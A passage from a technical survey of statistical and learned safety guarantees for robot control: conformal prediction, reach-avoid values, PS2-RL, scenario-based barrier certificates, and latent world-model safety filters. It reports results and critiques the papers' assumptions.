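The factor 1 − α is a more serious problem. It would be correct if the real path stayed inside the tube with probability at least 1 − α from every individual start. The theorem assumes a guarantee of this kind, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that probability only on average over starts. (As printed, the assumption gives a probability that the tube avoids the unsafe states, which is either true or false for a fixed start and tube.)

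Suppose 500 of 1,000 starts pass the check, and the real path leaves the tube in 100 of the 1,000 runs. All 100 of those runs could have begun from starts that passed, so only 400 runs are certain to be safe. The guaranteed share of safe runs is therefore the share of starts that pass minus α, or 50% − 10% = 40%. Multiplying 50% by 90% would give 450 safe runs, which is valid only if no more than 50 of the 100 runs that left the tube began from starts that passed. A robot that sets off only from starts that pass could leave its tube in 100 of 500 runs, or 20%, even though α is 10%.

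The table compares the published formula with subtraction for 2,000 starts.

| Share of starts that pass | Published formula | Subtracting α |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 87% |
| 90% | 74% | 77% |
| 50% | 40% | 37% |
| 30% | 23% | 17% |

When more than about 72% of the starts pass, the unnecessary factor 1 − δ lowers the published figure enough to offset the error. When fewer pass, the published figure is too high. The subtraction also assumes that the particular calibration set gives at least 90% coverage. With 900 calibration runs scored as whole trajectories, coverage could plausibly be as low as 88.3%. Allowing for that, if every start passes, the results support a safety probability of about 85%, with 90% confidence in the two samples together.

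The calibration runs alone could support a much stronger claim than the tube does. If none of the 1,000 runs violated the constraint, counting them would give 95% confidence that the probability of safety is above 99.7% for the same policy, starts and horizon. The tube is useful because it gives an answer for each start before the robot moves, but the statistical guarantee does not apply to each start individually.

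### Why the average can hide an unsafe start

Persistent safety is a property of each state, but the 90% target applies to all stops together. Suppose that only 5 of the engineer's 99 test stops were on a wet road. The 90th smallest error would come from a dry stop and might be only 0.5 m. That limit would meet the target by covering about 90% of all stops, but it would cover none of the wet ones. A gap of 30 m would pass the check on every road, and the car would crash every time the road was wet.

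The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) calls the average guarantee "marginal coverage" and the guarantee at a fixed point "conditional coverage". Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, recall that exact conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. When states are continuous, the calibration set almost never contains the exact state being checked, so the data can't rule out a very large error there. A method that must be right at every point for every possible distribution must therefore give limits too wide to be useful.

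Weaker forms of conditional coverage are possible. An engineer who can tell wet roads from dry ones can calibrate each group separately, though each group needs enough runs of its own. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that guarantees coverage for a point picked at random near the one of interest. In a safety certificate, this guarantee could still average a safe state with an unsafe one just across the boundary.

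### When the policy or the surroundings change

Conformal prediction also needs the next run to come from the same source as the calibration runs. If the engineer retrains the policy, the robot will visit different states, where the model may be less accurate. ReCORS handles this by calibrating after training, but any later change to the policy requires a new calibration, as does a change in the surroundings, such as the first frost of winter.

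Changes in a policy and changes in its environment can cause each other. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a car among pedestrians who react to it. An engineer calibrates a pedestrian predictor while the car drives cautiously, then uses the resulting error limits to let the car drive faster. The pedestrians then behave differently, so the old limits no longer apply.

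The method proposed there estimates how much a planned policy update could change the pedestrians' paths, and widens the limits before the update takes effect. For example, if the current limit is 2 m and driving 1 m/s faster can increase the prediction error by at most 0.5 m, the limit for the faster car is 2.5 m. The guarantee now depends on this sensitivity figure, a kind of smoothness assumption that conformal prediction had avoided.

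*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses sensitivity limits and compares them with several alternatives. One method reweights old runs by how likely they would be under the new policy, which preserves only average coverage. Another repeats the calibration until the policy and the data stabilize, but doesn't guarantee coverage after each intermediate update. A third adjusts the limits during operation and controls the long-run share of misses. A long-run miss rate of 10% could still be unsafe, because all the misses could happen while the car is close to the wall.

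### From a finite horizon to lasting safety

All these guarantees hold only up to the horizon. Repeating the check every 50 steps would not extend them indefinitely, because the risk can add up across successive 50-step blocks. Later blocks would also begin from states the policy had reached, not from the starting states used in calibration.

The alternative is to require the path to end in a set where the robot can stay safe forever, like the terminal set in SafeMPC. PS2-RL, introduced in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), starts with a small base set of this kind and uses reinforcement learning to reach it from as many states as possible. Its backup policy combines a learned safe-arrival policy, which brings the robot to the base set, with a simple controller that keeps it there.

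The safe-arrival policy maximises a value that works in the opposite direction from V, with higher numbers being better:

- 1 if the state is in the base set;
- 0 if the state violates the constraint;
- β times the value of the next state otherwise, where β is just below 1.

A policy that arrives safely after N steps therefore has value β^N, and one that fails has value 0. The recursion is a contraction, and discounting never changes which states count as successful. In the earlier reach-avoid example at γ = 0.99, the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues rejected a start that was 10 steps from the target. Here an arrival after 200 steps still has a positive value, 0.13. The value is higher for faster arrivals but does not depend on safety margins, so a path that passes a centimetre from an obstacle scores the same as an equally fast one that passes a metre away.

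The guarantee doesn't depend on how accurately a network learns this value. At each control step, the robot simulates the backup policy from its current state and computes how changing the action would alter the simulated path. A projection layer then replaces the task policy's proposed action with the closest action that satisfies barrier inequalities along the path and at its end. The backup policy's own action always satisfies them, so there is always an action to choose. If the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy reaches the base set safely within the horizon, it stays safe at every later step, however poor the task policy is.

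Yun and colleagues also train the task policy through this layer, so that it learns to work within the limits. They tested the method on a simulated lane-keeping vehicle and a 10-dimensional quadrotor flying a loop under a 3 m ceiling. Both reference paths deliberately leave the permitted region, so tracking them perfectly would cause a violation. The table gives typical tracking errors and the share of 10,000 test episodes without a violation. Model predictive shielding (MPS) also relies on a simulated recovery, while CBF-RL filters actions with a barrier function.

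| Method | Vehicle error | Safe episodes | Quadrotor error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |

The learned backup policy allowed better tracking than the hand-designed one because it could recover from more states. For the quadrotor, it recovered from 84% of task-relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. No quadrotor episode was safe when Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer after training. Training without the layer and adding it only afterwards kept every episode safe but made tracking more than 40% worse.

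### What the base set and the model have to satisfy

To construct the base set, Yun and colleagues assume that the system has an equilibrium, such as a steady hover, that lies strictly within the constraints and needs less than the full power of the motors. They also assume that a linear controller can stabilise the system near that point. They prove that, within a small enough region around the equilibrium, this controller keeps the system in the region, respects the motor limits and never violates the constraints. This is a region of attraction like the one that Berkenkamp and colleagues certified, but it can be tiny because the safe-arrival policy brings the system to it from states outside.

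The method also needs an exact, deterministic model in which the actions enter linearly. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace this model, but they leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work. The proof assumes the controller runs fast enough, because the layer checks the constraints only at a finite number of moments along the simulated path. Like the earlier guarantees, this one would be worthless on a wet road if the model predicted dry-road braking.

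An error tube could in principle cover the path to the base set, if the check required the last region of the tube to lie inside that set. The tube would still not cover what happens after the system enters the base set. A stopped car stays stopped even if its brakes are weaker than predicted, so the model error does no harm there. A hovering drone has to withstand gusts for as long as it flies, so its base set needs a disturbance limit that holds for all that time.

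### Two barrier certificates without a dynamics model

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) evaluate a policy from sampled runs, without a dynamics model. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses the camera images the policy receives into a short list of numbers. Two linear functions of these numbers serve as barrier certificates. One defines a strict safe region with a low permitted violation rate, ε₁, and the other defines a looser region with a higher rate, ε₂.

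Safety is least certain for states inside the generous region but outside the strict one. The method searches for starting states that lead to these states, trains the policy further from those starting states, and recomputes both certificates. The researchers assume that every starting state is safe and that deployment runs follow the same distribution as the sampled runs.

Both rates come from a formula based on scenario optimisation. If k of N runs violate the constraint and the certificate has m adjustable numbers, the formula gives

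ε ≥ (1/N)·(k + m − 1 + √(2k·ln(1/δ) + 2(m − 1)·ln(1/δ))).

The experiments used N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. With k = 50 and m = 11, the formula gives 8.9%, while the theorem from which Prashant and Easwaran derive it gives about 13.5%. The discrepancy is clearest with k = 0 and m = 1, where the formula gives a violation rate of zero after only 1,000 runs and the theorem gives 0.69%, which agrees with simple counting. The formula is therefore too optimistic. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the violation rate, so it does not support Prashant and Easwaran's claim that ε₁ is a lower bound on the true rate.

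The experiments tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and on CartPole. The table gives the reported values of ε₁ and ε₂ before and after the second training phase, and the results of two other ways of continuing training.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Targeted second phase | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
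| Ordinary PPO | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

The targeted training narrowed the range more than any other method in the comparison, with little or no loss of reward. Since the same formula produced all the figures, the ranking is more informative than the values. If correct, the upper figure of 0.18 for Ant would still allow nearly one run in five to end in a violation. It applies only to runs as long as the sampled ones.

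## Safe sets in learned world models, 2025 and 2026

Like Prashant and Easwaran's autoencoder, a world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, but it also predicts how those numbers will change when the robot acts. Its encoder turns images and other sensor readings into this list, called the latent state z, which describes the scene. Its transition model predicts the next latent state for each possible action. Both are neural networks that learn from recordings, so no engineer decides what the numbers mean.

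World models let engineers apply reachability analysis to hazards that are hard to express as a formula. For the braking car, an engineer can write down the state (speed and gap), the dynamics and the constraint function. For a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody has equations for how the sweets slide, but a photograph shows whether they have spilled. So the robot has to learn the state, the dynamics and the constraint from data, and an error in any of them can make the certificate wrong.

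### Latent-space reachability, step by step

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build what they call a latent safety filter in four steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions. The recordings have to include failures, because the model can't predict a kind of failure it has no data on.
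2. They label the recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier h(z) on the latent states. It is negative for safe states and positive for failures.
3. They use reinforcement learning to compute a safety value V(z) and a backup policy from trajectories that the world model simulates, so this step causes no real failures.
4. During operation, the world model predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small negative threshold, the backup policy takes over.

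The safety value follows the discounted equation of 2019, with the latent state replacing the true state. When the world model's predictions are random, the equation averages over them, and the average can again obscure a small chance of disaster. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several sampled predictions as a more cautious alternative.

Training pushes the classifier's output h(z) below −δ for safe images and above δ for failures, where δ is a positive constant. The output separates the two groups but doesn't measure a distance. For the braking car, V = −5 means five metres to spare, but a latent value of −0.3 has no such physical meaning, so it is hard to justify any particular threshold for the filter. Nakamura and colleagues used −0.4 in one simulation and −0.3 on a real robot.

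### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The filter received an image and the car's heading. It wrongly certified as safe about 1.4% of the states from which a collision was unavoidable, compared with 5% for a filter that learned from the exact state, but it also rejected more safe states (2.7% against 1.0%). Its backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states where this was possible, and the policy trained on the exact state did so from 246.

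In a simulated manipulation task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The safety value turned positive at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and increased successful lifts from 64% to 80%.

For the hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 150 showed the robot picking up the bag and spilling sweets. The researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 it lost a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled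 one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags are stiffer, and the researchers suspect that the encoder represented them as similar to Skittles bags but the transition model predicted their motion badly. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the safety value can combine.

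### Treating unreliable predictions as failures

A world model can also make a wrong prediction that looks normal. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with the simulated car. When the car enters a forbidden region that the recordings never covered, the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A safety value learned from this prediction wrongly counts the forbidden region as a way to reach safety.

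UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' method, measures how reliable the prediction is for the current latent state and action. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar isn't enough, because the jump ends in a familiar state. UNISafe trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution for the next latent state. The unreliability u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the predictions combined, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

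When two networks predict a single number with the same standard deviation, u is zero if their means agree, however large that standard deviation is. It is 0.12 if the means are one standard deviation apart and 0.67 if they are four apart. So u measures disagreement between the networks, not randomness that they all predict.

UNISafe then replaces the constraint function with

max{h(z), κ·(u − ε)},

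where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. Any transition with u above ε counts as a failure, so the backup policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

There are no labelled examples of situations missing from the data, so Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold ε on familiar ones. For each held-out trajectory, they find the level that u exceeds in only a small share of steps, such as 5%. They then use conformal calibration to set ε from these levels. With a 90% target, there is at least a 90% chance that u exceeds ε in no more than 5% of the steps of a new trajectory from the same source.

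This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar hazards the filter misses. Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the filter as a whole. In a test where the recordings never entered the forbidden region, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of doomed states. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting conditions. The last row shows results using the variance of the networks' predictions, which doesn't separate disagreement among them from noise.

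| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with variance | 18% | 28% | 54% | 50.9% |

Treating unreliable predictions as failures prevented a third of the failures that the earlier filter let through, but it overrode the task policy about five times as often. The experiment didn't measure how many of these overrides were unnecessary. The rise in unfinished runs from 1% to 8% suggests that some were, though the robot still completed the task more often.

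Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it down. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without the uncertainty measure.

A low u doesn't prove that a prediction is right. Suppose half the bottles in the recordings were full and half were empty, but they all look the same on camera. The networks can all learn that tilting a bottle causes a spill half the time. They agree, so u stays low, even though the robot can't predict whether the bottle it is holding will spill.

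### When the latent state hides the hazard

The bottle illustrates the main objection to latent safety filters. Suppose the braking car's camera can't distinguish a wet road from a dry one. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the car can stop on the dry road but not on the wet one, yet the encoder gives both situations the same latent state. Any certificate that depends only on the latent state has to accept both or reject both, and more training on the same images can't separate them.

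In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested two versions of this problem on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the images don't show whether the robot is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the images show a failure once it happens but lack the information needed to predict it.

The researchers created an estimation gap by having the robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C, but an ordinary colour camera can't measure temperature. A filter that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also received infrared images lifted it every time.

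The proposed repair uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but learns to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. With this model, the colour-only filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that infrared images remove 80% of the uncertainty about safety, while colour images remove 22%. The figure was still only 15% for the colour encoder after the new training, so the extra training didn't reveal the temperature. It seems to have helped the model learn that lifting the pan reduces the danger, so the backup policy could choose the right action, but the filter still couldn't detect when it was needed.

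In the test of the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice and had to avoid a spill. The colour-only world model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the planned movements that caused a spill. A model that also received touch-sensor readings made this mistake once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues corrected for this with conformal calibration, using 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold for each model that should let through about 12% of spill-causing movements on average. The colour-only filter then had to reject any plan with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the filter with touch. The table shows how often the robot went ahead with the pour in 50 trials of each kind.

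| Bottle | Colour images only | Colour images and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for full bottles. The colour-only filter did so by refusing most harmless pours as well, because it couldn't distinguish empty bottles from full ones. The guarantee limits accepted spills but not unnecessary refusals.

### Hazards that the encoder leaves out

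A world model's encoder sometimes discards a hazard that the camera shows, because it learns to make the next latent state predictable, which doesn't require keeping every obstacle. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in a simulated maze where a ball has to avoid the walls and a randomly placed block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

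The paper compares three ways of building the filter. The first uses the world model's latent state, and the second adds safety labels to the world model's training. The third, the proposed repair, leaves the world model unchanged and uses safety labels to train a separate encoder that only the filter uses. With conformal thresholds, each filter should accept at most 2% of hazardous actions on average.

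| Latent state used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% |

Each filter accepted about 2% of all hazards, as intended. The filter that used the world model's own latent state accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, but its overall rate stayed low because most hazards in the test involved walls, which it handled well. The guarantee limits only the average rate, so it allowed a higher rate for the block, as it did for wet roads in the braking example.

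Mootz and colleagues also measure what share of safe transitions a filter must refuse when it relies on latent states. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all ten to avoid the hazard. They define the overlap as the share of all safe transitions that fall in such mixed cells, and prove that it is the smallest share this kind of filter can refuse if it accepts no recorded hazard.

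The overlap was 96–97% for the world model's own latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on cell size. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, which is why the actual filters refused far fewer safe actions. The overlap is more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting how often a particular filter will intervene.

In another test, a planner steered the ball towards a goal. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder reduced collisions to 7%, and the planner still reached 72% of the goals. The filter with the world model's own latent state reduced collisions to 4%, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals.

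The guarantee assumes that new hazards follow the same distribution as the calibration hazards. Under that assumption, the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most 2%. If the backup policy can also keep the system recoverable from any recoverable state, the chance of leaving the recoverable states in one step is at most 2%. The guarantee does not cover the planner test, because the calibration data came from random actions and a planner chooses different ones. The 2% limit applies to a single step, so the risk can accumulate over a run.

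A separate encoder can recover only information that the sensors provide. It could help with a visible block, but not with the temperature of wax that looks the same hot or cold.

### One filter for several robots

The conformal thresholds in these studies provide guarantees for individual decisions or trajectories. Attempts in 2026 to reuse one filter across robots and written constraints have so far produced measured failure rates but no guarantees.

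In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a single safety value and backup policy for several two-armed robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one robot but make another's elbow hit an obstacle. CrossSafe therefore represents a robot as a sequence of links and describes each link's position, motion and surroundings. The same networks process every link, so the filter can control arms with different numbers of joints.

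The image encoder comes from an existing robot model, but the filter learns by acting in a simulator. The constraint function uses the approximate distance between a set of spheres representing the robot and a box representing the obstacle. CrossSafe thus avoids errors from a learned transition model or failure classifier, although the simplified shapes can overlap when the robot isn't touching the obstacle. The researchers trained five versions, each on four of the five robots, and tested them on all five robots. They placed an obstacle in the robot's path, and the task planner ignored it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, averaged over five tasks.

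| Robot | No filter | Robot included in training | Robot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

The filter reduced collisions on four of the five unfamiliar robots, including Franka-Panda, which has seven joints per arm, while all the training robots had six. On the fifth, Piper, using the filter was worse than using none. Filters trained on only one robot averaged 54.4% on unfamiliar robots, so variety in training seems to help, although results varied widely between versions.

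About two runs in five ended in a collision, even on familiar robots. This may be partly because of the discount factor of 0.9. At 25 decisions a second, a collision one second away has only about 7% of the weight of an immediate one, so it does little to make the filter act early.

### Constraints given as images or words

The filter of Nakamura and colleagues needs a new safety value whenever the constraint changes. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the constraint an input instead. The user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and latent states count as failures if their similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold. During training, the method uses images from the world model's recordings as constraints.

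*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) conditions a safety filter on written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model encodes the instruction together with the camera images and the robot's position, so the same scene can have different safety values under different instructions.

In simulation, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs when the robot moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped a table. With a filter that received the objects' exact positions, the robot still collided in 46% of block-moving runs and 48% of wiping runs, so poor vision doesn't explain all the remaining collisions.

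The researchers then tested the filter on objects and colours absent from its training. In the stacking tasks, the robot had to pick up coloured blocks in a stated order. It never did this without the filter.

| Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the named object, moving a block | 26% | 52% |
| Collisions with the named object, wiping a table | 38% | 56% |
| Correct order, three blocks | 80% | 82% |
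| Correct order, four blocks | 64% | 44% |

The filter coped with new colours in the three-block task, but collisions were much more frequent with unfamiliar objects. The new constraints were also all of familiar types, such as avoiding an object or picking up a particular block. An instruction not to spill a drink would require a different kind of constraint function.

The simulator supplied the distances that defined failure in these experiments. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could judge failures instead. They showed 250 images of failures and 250 safe images to 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures. Several others classified almost every image as safe. If such a model had supplied the training labels, the filter would have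 learned to treat many failures as safe.
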